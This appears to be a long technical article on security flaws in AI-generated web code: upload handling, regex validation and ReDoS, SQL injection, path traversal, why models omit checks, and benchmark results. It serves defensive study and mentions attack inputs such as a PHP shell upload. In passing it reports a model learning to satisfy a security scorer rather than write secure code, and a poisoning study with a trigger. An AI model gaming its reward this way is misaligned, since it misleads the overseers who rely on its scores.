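Model-written code may check upload size using `request.content_length`, which comes from a header set by the sender. MITRE distinguishes a file's specified size from its actual size for this reason. A request sent in chunks has no such header, so a test like `if request.content_length and request.content_length > limit` never rejects it.

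With `MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH` set, Flask refuses a request whose declared size is over the limit and stops reading one that turns out to exceed it. The limit applies to the whole request, including the other form fields, so it has to be slightly above 5 MB to allow a 5 MB file. The program then measures the size of the file alone.

The UK Department for Education's *Handling files* standard also requires a storage limit for each user, because a thousand 4 MB files could fill a disk even though each passes the size check. Like Python's maintainers, the standard also calls for limits on what an archive may contain. *Security for Legal SaaS* gives the classic example of a 42 KB archive whose nested layers expand to 4.5 petabytes. PDFs also contain compressed sections, so a small one can use a lot of memory when a library opens it.

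### Serving an upload that can run

A malicious file in storage does nothing until a program runs it. *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of generated server programs, defines CWE-434, which covers this danger, as accepting "dangerous file types that are automatically processed within its environment".

The web server itself may run an uploaded file. Servers set up for PHP execute any `.php` file in certain directories when someone requests it. If the application saves uploads there under their original extensions, an attacker can upload `shell.php` and run it by requesting its URL.

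Code in an uploaded file may also run in a visitor's browser. Flask doesn't execute files in its `static` folder, but it sends `page.html` from there as a web page. A script in that page runs as part of the print shop's own site, so it can place orders as a logged-in customer.

The program should therefore keep uploads outside any directory that the web server publishes, and return them only as downloads:

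```python
response = send_file(path, mimetype="application/octet-stream",
                     as_attachment=True, download_name="document.pdf")
response.headers["X-Content-Type-Options"] = "nosniff"
return response
```

Here `path` comes from a database record. The type `application/octet-stream` means unspecified binary data, `as_attachment` makes the browser save the file instead of displaying it, and `nosniff` stops it from guessing another type. OWASP's *Secure File Upload Architecture* accepts either serving files as downloads in this way or serving them from an unrelated domain, where a script in the file cannot act as part of the main site. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found no program that kept uploads in an isolated directory with restricted execution rights.

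Static analysis detects this weakness poorly. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues built one of their ten tasks around it, yet found no cases in the models' initial code for that task. *Security of LLM-generated Code* also found no cases with CodeQL, so it used GPT-4o to look for the weakness and counted 130 cases in 567 programs. That count depends on GPT-4o's judgment, and GPT-4o had written some of the programs. Still, the Go handler described above accepts every type of file, and it came from the task for which the first study reported no cases.

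### Format checks by regular expression

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes text. For the order number, the pattern `[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{4}` means two capital letters, a hyphen and four digits. Whether it works as validation depends on the Python function that applies it:

| Input | `re.search` | `re.match` | `re.match` with `^` and `$` | `re.fullmatch` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
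| `AB-1234` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `xxAB-1234` | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| `AB-1234<script>` | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| `AB-1234` and a final newline | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

In Python, `re.search` looks for the pattern anywhere in the text, while `re.match` requires it at the start but ignores whatever follows. The anchors `^` and `$` mark the start and end, but Python's `$` also matches just before a final newline. JavaScript's normally doesn't, so a pattern copied unchanged from browser code to a Python server can become weaker. Only `re.fullmatch` requires the entire text to match.

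A newline is a risk if the program writes the value to a log. If the pattern has no end anchor, an attacker can send a valid order number, a newline and a complete false log entry. With `$`, the attacker can add only a trailing newline, which can split an entry but not forge one. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of generated code over time, lists log injection (CWE-117) among the weaknesses that recur. It also lists response splitting (CWE-113), in which line breaks in an HTTP header let an attacker control the rest of the response.

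Anchors can also apply to only part of a pattern. If the shop has two kinds of order number, it might check them with `^AB-[0-9]{4}|CD-[0-9]{4}$`. The vertical bar divides the whole pattern, so `re.search` accepts any text that starts with an AB number or ends with a CD number. Putting one pair of parentheses around both alternatives fixes this. In Python, `\d` matches digits from many scripts, so `[0-9]` is safer if later code expects only the digits 0 to 9.

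### Patterns that take too long

Some patterns give the right answer but need an enormous amount of time. This is CWE-1333, and an attack that exploits it is called ReDoS, for regular expression denial of service. A model might check the customer's name like this:

```python
re.fullmatch(r"([A-Za-z]+[ '-]?)+", customer)
```

The pattern describes one or more groups of letters, each optionally followed by a space, apostrophe or hyphen. It accepts `Mary O'Reilly` immediately. Problems arise when a long run of letters is followed by a forbidden character, as in `aaaa!`.

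1. The first group takes all four letters. The next character is `!`, so the match fails.
2. Python goes back and tries a group of three letters followed by a group of one. This is possible because the separator is optional. It fails at the same `!`.
3. Python tries two and two, then two, one and one, and so on through every way of dividing the letters.

Four letters can be divided in 8 ways, and *n* letters in 2^(*n*−1) ways. For 30 letters that is more than 500 million.

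*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) measured this kind of growth while testing a search feature in a generated JavaScript application. The test strings were a run of the letter `a` followed by an exclamation mark. Ten letters took 0.07 milliseconds, 25 took 208 and 30 took 6,655. The last five letters multiplied the time by 32, so each letter doubled it. At that rate 40 letters would take nearly two hours. (That application had a further fault, since it built the pattern from the visitor's own search text, which allows an attacker to supply a slow pattern.)

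A length limit of 100 characters, which is reasonable for a name, therefore doesn't solve the problem. The pattern has to leave only one way to divide the letters:

```python
re.fullmatch(r"[A-Za-z]+(?:[ '-][A-Za-z]+)*", customer)
```

Now a new group can begin only after a separator. On a run of letters without one, Python gives up almost immediately.

Bhuiyan and Çakar (2024) report in *SoK*, a review of the research, that ReDoS has caused outages at Cloudflare and Stack Overflow, but that many mainstream regex engines now have defences and hardly any studies had tested attacks on real systems. More worryingly, Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, studied the US government's vulnerability database and found that ReDoS reports were becoming more common and that attackers were much more likely to exploit these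 flaws than others. The danger depends heavily on the program's regex engine. Python's standard `re` module uses the trial and error described above and has no time limit.

Estimates of how many regexes in generated code are vulnerable vary with the detection tool. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) extracted 1,203 regexes from code in ChatGPT conversations, most of them with GPT-3.5. It counted 354 as vulnerable, but one of its four tools flagged 568 and another only 16. The researchers think 354 is too high, because some of the regexes may never receive untrusted input. Security prompts can make vulnerable regexes more common, since models often respond to these prompts by adding regexes.

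### Valid input still needs safe handling

`O'Reilly` is a valid name, and a validator that rejects it is wrong. But the apostrophe also marks the end of a piece of text in SQL, the language of most databases:

```python
db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer = '{customer}'")
db.execute("SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer = ?", (customer,))
```

In the first line, the apostrophe ends the name early, and the database parses `Reilly` as part of the command. An attacker can add conditions or commands in the same way, which is called SQL injection. The second line is a parameterised query, which passes the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never interprets the name as SQL.

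Web pages have the same problem with different characters. A customer may legitimately be called `Smith <Print> Ltd`, but a browser would treat `<Print>` as a tag. HTML escaping turns the brackets into `&lt;` and `&gt;`, which the browser displays as ordinary brackets. Flask escapes values automatically in HTML templates, but not in strings that the program returns directly. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues show o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, completing a greeting function with `return f"Hello, {username}!"`. Flask sends that text as a web page, so the browser will run any script in the name.

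The program should store the name as the user entered it and escape it only when building a page. If the program escapes the name before storing it, the database holds `O&#39;Reilly`, and a printed invoice may show that text. Logs, SQL and HTML each have different special characters, so no single escaped version works for all three.

Safe handling, such as parameterised queries and HTML escaping, doesn't replace validation. A parameterised query will still store an order for −5 copies. Some input needs both. If customers can enter a link, the program has to escape it and also check that the address uses an allowed scheme, such as `https`, because escaping doesn't stop a `javascript:` address from running code when someone clicks it.

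In Rashidi's sample, models handled database queries and the display of user input much better than uploads. They used parameterised queries in 88% of the database programs, and templates with automatic escaping in all the programs that displayed user input. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tests a security prompt that explicitly asks for input validation, parameterised queries and output encoding, so a model has no reason to treat one as a substitute for another.

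### The corrected endpoint

```python
MAX_PDF = 5 * 1024 * 1024
UPLOADS = Path("/srv/print-uploads")   # not published by the web server
REFERENCE = re.compile(r"[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{4}")
app.config["MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH"] = MAX_PDF + 64 * 1024

@app.post("/jobs")
def create_job():
    file = request.files.get("document")
    reference = request.form.get("reference", "")
    copies = request.form.get("copies", type=int)
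    customer = request.form.get("customer", "").strip()

    if file is None or not file.filename.lower().endswith(".pdf"):
        abort(400)
    if not REFERENCE.fullmatch(reference):
        abort(400)
    if copies is None or not 1 <= copies <= 20:
        abort(400)
    if not 1 <= len(customer) <= 100 or not customer.isprintable():
        abort(400)

    file.stream.seek(0, os.SEEK_END)
    size = file.stream.tell()
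    file.stream.seek(0)
    start = file.stream.read(5)
    file.stream.seek(0)
    if size >= MAX_PDF or start != b"%PDF-":
        abort(400)

    job_id = secrets.token_hex(16)
    file.save(UPLOADS / job_id)
    with get_db() as db:               # the shop's SQLite database
        db.execute(
            "INSERT INTO jobs (id, reference, copies, customer, status)"
            " VALUES (?, ?, ?, ?, 'unchecked')",
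            (job_id, reference, copies, customer))
    return {"job": job_id}, 201
```

| Part of the code | Reason |
|---|---|
| `MAX_CONTENT_LENGTH` | Stops a huge request before it fills the disk. The extra 64 KB leaves room for the other fields. |
| Extension | Catches an empty form or a Word document chosen by mistake. It doesn't stop an attacker. |
| `fullmatch` | Rejects anything before or after the order number, including a newline. |
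| `type=int` and the range | Text such as `abc` or `nan` becomes `None`, and the range excludes `-5` and `1000`. |
| Length and `isprintable` | Limits the name and excludes line breaks. With no regex, `O'Reilly`, `Zoë` and `王芳` are all acceptable. |
| `size >= MAX_PDF` | Rejects a file that is slightly too big but fits within the extra 64 KB. |
| `%PDF-` | Rejects other files renamed to `.pdf`, unless someone has forged the marker. |
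| Random name in `UPLOADS` | Keeps the file out of reach of a server that might run it. |
| Question marks in the SQL | Keep an apostrophe in the name from changing the command. |
| `'unchecked'` | Holds the job until a separate, restricted process has opened the PDF, counted its pages and scanned it. |

The endpoint still needs a login check and a per-customer storage limit, and downloads need a login check and the ownership check described earlier. In Vanta's study, the handlers that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote without a security prompt both let anyone download other people's documents.

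## Why models leave the checks out

Strong models wrote the upload handlers in Vanta's study, but the handlers lacked steps that ordinary security guides recommend. Researchers have proposed several reasons for such omissions. The public code that a model learned from may lack the check, or the request, the tests and the training rewards may never have required it. The model may also be able to recognise the flaw but not use that ability while writing code.

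*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) argues that the usual experiments can't distinguish a model that lacks security knowledge from one that makes an unsafe assumption when the request is vague. This matters for prompt writing because a reminder may bring out something the model can already do, but it can't supply a rule the model never learned.

### A file server copied since 2010

The best-documented case of copying is the small Node.js file server that Akhoundali and colleagues studied. It joins the requested path to the base directory without checking that the result stays inside that directory. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010 and is on GitHub Gist, where users have starred it 543 times and copied it 204 times.

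A developer commented in 2012 that the code was vulnerable. Another raised the same concern in 2014, but someone tested the code and declared it safe. The argument repeated itself in 2018. (The testers probably used browsers or curl, which normally remove the `..` segments before sending a request.)

Meanwhile the code spread. A community document for Mozilla developers included it in 2015 and kept the flaw until 2022. In late 2015 it reached Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where the flaw remained through several edits. On another Stack Overflow page, a developer suspected the flaw but couldn't demonstrate it, and readers kept assuming the code was safe. Several Node.js courses also taught the code.

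The researchers searched GitHub by keyword to see how far it had spread, and collected 40,546 projects. Static analysis flagged 8,397 files. They were able to run 4,489 of these, and their attacks succeeded against 1,756. The real number is probably much higher, partly because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query. When the researchers manually started 30 popular projects that their automated system couldn't run, 9 were vulnerable. By publication, their reports had led to fixes in only 63 projects.

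They then asked several popular chatbots to write a static file server, a program that returns stored files unchanged, without third-party libraries. They ran each procedure ten times per chatbot and attacked every resulting program.

| Request | Exploitable programs |
|---|---|
| A file server, with no mention of security | 76 of 80 |
| A follow-up in the same conversation, asking the chatbot to make it secure | 42 of 80 |
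| A secure file server, requested from the start | 56 of 80 |

GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never produced a secure program under any of these requests. Both are early chatbots, so the percentages are not an estimate for current models. The ban on libraries also made the task harder because it excluded ready-made functions that include the check, so the chatbot had to write the part that the public examples get wrong.

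Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had learned the vulnerable pattern, which is plausible, but their experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers had no access to the training data and no comparison model trained without the pattern. Their attacks confirmed that the programs were vulnerable but couldn't show that the code was copied. Joining two paths and opening the result is also the shortest way to do the job, so a programmer who had never seen the 2010 gist might well write the same thing. The researchers say it is unclear whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials had more influence.

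*From Model to Breach* (Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) tested some newer models with downloadable weights, though in Python and with CodeQL instead of real attacks. It reworded each of 17 programming tasks from a 2021 benchmark ten times and generated 25 programs per wording. Its score combines a flaw's severity with its frequency, and drops by one point when the frequency halves. All seven models did about equally badly on one path traversal task, scoring 6.9 or 7.0. On another, the scores ranged from 0.0 to 6.8. DeepSeek Coder scored 0.0 there and 6.9 on the first, so a model that handles paths safely in one program may not do so in another.

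The same models scored close to zero on all three SQL injection tasks. Copying from public code could explain the difference if that code uses parameterised queries more often than containment checks, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

### Changing the training data

Changing only the training data is a better test of the copying explanation. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and H. (2025) used static analysis to filter a collection of Python functions, keeping only those with no detectable vulnerability. They trained one model on the filtered collection and another on the original, then compared the code each wrote from short descriptions. They conclude that secure training data is important but that model designs and evaluation also need improvement.

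Such a filter is worst at catching missing checks, because static analysis mostly recognises dangerous code that is present. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) tested programs from 12 models on 899 tasks that have both functional and security tests. Static analysers reported a flaw of the relevant type in only 15% of the programs that worked but were insecure, and in 12% of the secure ones. A collection filtered this way could still contain thousands of unchecked path joins.

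*Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on code quality, lists ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. In one, researchers added malicious hardware designs containing a trigger to the training data, and the trained model reproduced the malicious part whenever the trigger appeared. This shows that a model can learn a flaw from examples, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly a model absorbs an accidental flaw that appears in public code alongside correct versions.

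A single bad example in the prompt seems to have little effect. *Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025) gave models either vulnerable or patched code as context and found that the patched code did not reduce how often the models reproduced the vulnerabilities. The paper interprets this as a sign that models resist picking up a flaw from one example.

Copying from public code also can't be the full explanation, because later training can make vulnerable code less or more common. Vallez and colleagues tested several models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The vulnerable share of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs fell from 28.2% to 11.5%, and CodeGemma's fell from 32.8% to 10.4%, but CodeLlama 70B's rose from 27.5% to 37.4%. These figures cover every program with valid syntax, whether or not it worked.

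### Requests and rewards that leave out the attacker

Most of the prompts in these experiments describe what the program should do for an honest user and don't mention security, and real users rarely mention it either. One prompt in *Security of LLM-generated Code* asks for a Flask function that takes a name from the URL, opens the file `images/name` and sends it to the browser. This almost amounts to asking for code that joins the name to the path without checking it. Google's Gemini wrote the function more or less as described, and the program was open to path traversal. IBM's watsonx used `send_from_directory`, which made its program safe.

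The password programs in that study show more directly how closely models follow the request. Many of the programs that hashed passwords left out a salt unless the prompt specified one. A salt is random data that makes two hashes of the same password different.

The task also matters much more than the choice of model. Rahman and colleagues found that the task explained 57% of the variation in whether a working program was insecure, while the model explained 6%. For 86% of the insecure programs, all the other samples from the same model, task and randomness setting were insecure too, so these omissions are usually consistent. But the figures don't show whether the cause is an incomplete request or copying, since public code may also usually get the same tasks wrong.

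Some of the security tests enforced a limit that the prompt never stated. Every method that Rahman and colleagues used to judge the code performed poorly on those tasks. This would be expected if the missing information was a fact about the application, such as the print shop's 5 MB limit, which a model cannot infer from knowledge of security.

Reinforcement learning rewards could have a similar effect. The model writes many programs, each is scored automatically, and training makes the kinds that score highly more likely. If the score depends only on functional tests, a server without a containment check gets the same score as one with it. In Rahman and colleagues' sample, 38,774 programs passed their functional tests, and 14,495 of those failed a security test. A reward based only on functional tests would have given all 38,774 the full score.

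This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of any commercial model. A direct test would train the same model with and without a security reward. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) trained two small Qwen models with rewards that combined functional tests with various security scores, then measured the share of programs that passed the functional tests and resisted the security tests. For the larger model, that share was 68.7% with the paper's own security score, 57.1% with a static analyser's score and 54.5% with a score from a model trained to judge security.

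The choice of reward affects how often the code is secure. But all six training versions included some security reward, so the comparison can't show how much harm a reward for functionality alone does. Adding a security score also doesn't guarantee secure code. With the two weaker scores, the smaller model's secure-and-correct rate eventually fell while its training reward kept rising, which suggests that it was learning to satisfy the scorer.

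Developers' published benchmarks are even weaker evidence. Vallez and colleagues report that new model releases usually include results on correctness benchmarks but almost never on established security benchmarks. They suspect that a trade-off between security and functionality has held back fixes. That may be right, but the improvements in Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma show that training a model to be more useful doesn't always make its code less secure.

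### Recognising a flaw after writing it

*Security of LLM-generated Code* argues that models put functionality ahead of security. It also states that models can identify vulnerabilities in their own code, but its experiment didn't test that claim. Only GPT-4o searched the seven tools' programs for weaknesses, and the six it looked for did not include path traversal or improper input validation. GPT-4o reported 60 flaws in its own 81 programs, but the study doesn't give an accuracy figure for those reports, and the other six tools never reviewed their own code. Some programs did contain comments saying the code was insecure, such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

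*Broken by Default* tested whether models could find vulnerabilities in their own code. It used 89 programs for which a mathematical solver had found an input that triggers a flaw, and asked the model that had written each program to review it for vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of them, or 79%. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o caught 12 of 18.

The 79% score is easy to overinterpret. Every program in the test was flawed, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. About three quarters of the programs were in C, and the typical flaw was an integer overflow, a calculation whose result is too large for the space reserved for it. Recognising an integer overflow is a different skill from noticing that a file server lacks a containment check.

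Rahman and colleagues avoid the problem of having only flawed programs by comparing secure and insecure programs for the same task. They show a model each finished program twice, once with an instruction to review its security and once with an instruction to review its style. They then measure where the security instruction makes the model less likely to reproduce the existing code. If a check is missing, the drop appears at the line that would have come right after it.

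When models reviewed their own programs this way, choosing by the score yielded a secure program 67.5% of the time, compared with 54% for a random choice. The score ranked the vulnerable statement first in 51% of insecure programs, against 9% by chance. Ranking statements by the models' uncertainty while writing put the vulnerable one first in only 5%. Review therefore revealed information about the flaw that barely showed in the model's confidence while writing. Some smaller models didn't show the effect. For Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, the score picked a secure program 50% of the time, which was below chance for its samples.

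Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, activations in the middle layers differed between secure and insecure code. Activations for programs with improper input validation formed a fairly distinct cluster, separate from those for programs with memory errors.

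The researchers say that models are often "aware" of the flaws they write. Separate clusters don't establish that, because researchers can extract information from a model that it doesn't use to choose the next word. Their second experiment is more convincing. They calculated the average difference in activations between secure and insecure examples and added it while the model was writing. In one program, this replaced an SQL command assembled from user input with a parameterised query. However, they used small, older models and found it easier to push Llama towards insecure code than secure code.

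Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can check whether those steps mention security. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran six recent open-weight reasoning models on 173 tasks and searched their reasoning for words such as "security" and "vulnerable". On one of its two benchmarks, five of the six models used such words in fewer than 30% of the cases where they delivered insecure code. Even when the reasoning mentioned security, between 5% and 61% of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model and benchmark.

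In one example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a user-supplied prefix. Early in its reasoning, the model listed `#` and `?` among the characters that make a prefix invalid, but the check it wrote rejects only slashes and empty strings. An attacker can supply `evil.com#`, and because `#` ends the host name, the request goes to `evil.com`. The model reviewed its draft, concluded that the validation was sufficient and delivered the code unchanged.

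Other evidence, however, points to missing knowledge. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that models that were worse at classifying vulnerabilities also tended to write more of them. The correlation is hard to interpret, since a more capable model would probably do better at both tasks. But together with the failures of the small models in Rahman and colleagues' test, it is a reason not to assume that models always have the knowledge.

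### Which causes a prompt can address

The explanations lead to different predictions about two kinds of prompt. A general security instruction asks for secure code without naming a weakness or a check. A check-specific instruction states the exact check, which input to reject, and how the code should fail.

| If the main cause is | General security instruction | Check-specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
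| A copied pattern | Helps only if the model has also learned a safe pattern | Should help, since it describes the safe pattern |
| An incomplete request | Helps with common attacks, but not with unstated limits | Should help a lot |
| Unused knowledge | Should help a lot | Should help a lot |
| Missing knowledge | Shouldn't help | Helps if the instruction is detailed enough |

The Leiden chatbots don't fit any of these rows perfectly. Asking for security from the start reduced the exploitable programs from 76 to 56, so at least some of the chatbots were able to write safer code. But if a reminder had been enough, far fewer than 56 programs should have remained exploitable. The follow-up request worked better, perhaps because the chatbot had finished code to review, though a second attempt might also have helped by itself.

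The integer overflows in *Broken by Default* are harder to explain as knowledge the models failed to use. The models recognised most of these flaws on review, yet a system prompt that told them to guard against integer overflow barely changed the rate of memory allocation flaws. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since most public C code lacks the guard. Their result suggests that a model can keep a strong habit even when it knows about the weakness and the prompt names it. *SecureForge* (2026) found that more than 13% of the code from newer frontier models remained vulnerable when the prompt asked for secure code and included a static analyser's guidelines.

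Precise instructions have worked better. When Akhoundali and colleagues simply asked chatbots to fix the traversal, the patches were erratic. They then told GPT-4 to reject any request containing two dots and change nothing else, which produced valid patches for 1,600 of the 1,756 vulnerable projects. GPT-4 had up to 20 attempts at each project, with automatic tests after each attempt, so the figure overstates what a single prompt would achieve.

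Han and colleagues got a similar improvement by interrupting the model as it reasoned. A static analyser scanned the draft code and, when it found a likely flaw, inserted a warning with the type of weakness, the offending code and advice on fixing it. They tried this with two models on tasks where the models had previously written vulnerable code. The share of solutions that were both secure and correct rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The warning both reminded the models of the problem and told them how to fix it, so the experiment can't show which kind of help they had needed. The analyser also worked from the draft code, whereas someone writing a prompt has to know in advance which check to ask for.

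## How often the flaws appear when the prompt does not mention security

The published share of model-written programs that are insecure ranges from under 1% to well over half. The best-known figure, from the security company Veracode, doesn't cover file paths.

### Rates for path traversal

Two studies from October 2026 attacked running code from recent models and counted path flaws separately.

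In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from 150 vulnerabilities in real projects. For each one, they removed the vulnerable code and asked a coding agent to write a replacement from a description of what the software should do. The description never mentioned security. Hidden functional tests checked whether the new code worked, and an exploit test replayed an attack on the original flaw. Each vulnerability produced three tasks of different sizes: writing a function, a whole file, and a large part of the project's source code.

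The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and at Alibaba, which supplied the computing resources. Alibaba also makes one of the six models, Qwen3.8-Max, which drafted the task descriptions and helped to write the tests. That role probably gave the model no great advantage, since it ranked in the middle of the six.

| Kind of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Working and secure, all six models | Worst to best model |
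|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% | 29–42% |
| Path and file | 24 | 24.3% | 17–33% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% | 19–29% |
| Input validation | 16 | 14.6% | 8–21% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% | 0–4% |

The other three quarters of the path and file attempts were not all vulnerable, because some of the programs simply didn't work. Across the whole benchmark, between 9% and 26% of each model's programs failed the functional tests. If the path tasks were typical, roughly 60% of them ended in code that worked and that an attacker could exploit. (The category's name suggests that it is a little wider than CWE-22.)

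Wu and colleagues explain the order of the table by what each defence requires. A memory check concerns the line that the agent is writing, and careful code includes it even when the prompt doesn't mention security. Which input to reject is often a policy decision that the description doesn't state. This fits the incomplete-request explanation, though the results for path handling are closer to those for injection than to those for input validation.

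The tasks in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* are much smaller. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum tested 32 models on 119 tasks from CWEval, an academic benchmark. In each task, the model completes one function, and a test then attacks the result. The function's description involves a risky operation but doesn't ask for security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task.

In the newest generation, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the OpenAI and DeepSeek flagships, did well on path traversal, and both had improved strongly on their predecessors. For every other model in that generation, at least half of the working programs were vulnerable. Those other models evidently include the cheaper ones from OpenAI and DeepSeek, so a developer who switches to one to save money may get code that doesn't check paths.

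Path traversal was clearly rarer in Go than in the other languages. The C and C++ programs for unpacking archives reproduced an existing extraction example. But Go did badly in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where only 13.9% of attempts were working and secure. They attribute much of the difference between languages to the weaknesses in each language's tasks. Choosing Go may therefore reduce path traversal without making the rest of the program safer.

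Neither study includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6, so their path rates may already be out of date for the strongest models.

An older study, *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), reports a far lower number. It used SonarQube, a commercial static analyser, to scan 4,442 Java programs written by each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. "Path-traversal & Injection" made up between 27% and 34% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the model.

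These percentages are shares of the vulnerabilities found, not of the programs. Multiplying them by each model's total vulnerabilities gives 48 findings for Claude Sonnet 4, 38 for GPT-4o and 174 for all five models. Across 22,210 programs, that is a rate of 0.8%. The rate for path traversal alone must be lower because the category also includes injection.

The rate is low largely because the tasks were a broad set of programming problems, many of which don't require the program to open a file named by an outsider. Static analysis also tends not to detect missing checks. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when someone asks for a download endpoint, where the program has to handle a path.

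### The Veracode series

Veracode (2026) announced on October 29 that the average model passed 62% of its security tests, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%. Veracode sells code scanners and pays for the tests itself.

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) tests models on 80 tasks in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. In each task, the model completes a function described in a comment, which it can do securely or insecurely, and the prompt gives no security guidance. Veracode then runs its own static analyser on the code. The company also reports whether the syntax is valid, which it now nearly always is, but not whether the function works as intended.

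The tasks cover four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (untrusted text that runs as a script in a web page) and log injection. None of them covers path traversal. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compares the July and October results by category:

| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
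| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

Vonk, a blogger who builds a website with Claude, suggests that models got better at avoiding cross-site scripting because the fix is nearly always the same. The program writes text into the page with `textContent` instead of `innerHTML`, or uses a template that escapes it, as modern frameworks do by default. Log injection has no such standard fix, so the model has to work out whether a logged value came from a user.

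If that is right, models should handle paths more safely in Flask, which has a ready-made safe function, than in a plain Node.js server, where they have to write the containment check themselves. Veracode's results can't show whether they do.

Part of the rise from 56% to 62% may come from adding stronger models, since the July round tested 11 models and the October round tested 18. The category results barely moved, and a three-point gain in one of the four categories adds less than one point to the average.

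Vonk also noticed that the October figures are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the four categories average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have weighted the categories differently. But the spring update has five tasks for every combination of language and weakness, and with that design all three averages should agree.

The category averages were already below the headline figure before October, at 49% against 55% in spring and 49% against 56% in July. In October Veracode also gave average scores of 55% for large models and 51% for small ones, both well below the overall 62%. The breakdowns may include older models that the headline figure leaves out, which would explain why they change so slowly, but Veracode hasn't given a reason for the difference.

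The October announcement calls 73% a record, ahead of a previous high of 68% from GPT-5.5, which led Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July. But the spring update reported scores of 70% to 72% for GPT-5 models using extended reasoning. The new score is one to three points higher than those, or one or two more passes on 80 tasks.

### Working code that still has the flaw

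A program that does nothing passes a security test, so a more demanding measure counts only programs that also work.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a July study that used this measure. Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report ran the study. Checkmarx, which sells application security products, paid for it but said it had not designed the tests or influenced the conclusions. Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks from two existing benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. The model writes short pieces of code in CyberSecEval and works in an open-source project that once had a real vulnerability in SusVibes.

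The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. An earlier generation had solved only 44% to 61%. In one of the two benchmarks, the model that most often wrote correct code had the worst security result. Kabanov also found that models sometimes described the exact defence in their planning notes and then left it out of the program, much as Qwen did with the `#` in a host name.

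Lagonsin gives no separate rate for path traversal, so the study supports only a general claim about omitted defences.

SusVibes, from Carnegie Mellon University, turns commits that fixed vulnerabilities in open-source Python projects into programming tasks with functional and security tests. It is also the basis of the Agent Security League, a public ranking of coding agents run by Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for such agents. The League, presented in *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, uses 200 tasks from 108 projects, covering 77 types of weakness. Because the original fixes are public, Endor Labs cleans the agents' workspaces and checks for cheating.

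The newest results date from May 30, 2026. A selection shows how much the ranking depends on the program that runs the model as well as on the model:

| Agent | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.4% | 20.7% |
| Cursor | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% |
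| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% |

The top score is 24.0%. In Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 completed as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but produced fewer than half as many secure solutions. GPT-5.5 completed far more tasks in Cursor than in Codex, OpenAI's own agent, with almost no gain in security.

Small differences in this table don't mean much. None of the percentages above 30% could be a share of 200 tasks, because every such share is a multiple of half a percentage point. All but one of the League's scores fit a total of 179, so Endor Labs apparently left some tasks out. If the total was 179, Cursor with GPT-5.5 solved 43 tasks securely and Codex solved about 40. The ranking has only one security score per agent, so it can't show which agent handles paths best.

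### Why the rates differ so much

The same model can look fairly safe or very unsafe depending on the test. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, 13% of the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol worked but failed the security test, compared with 64% in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. GPT-5.5 passed 68% of Veracode's tests in July but scored 24.0% in the League.

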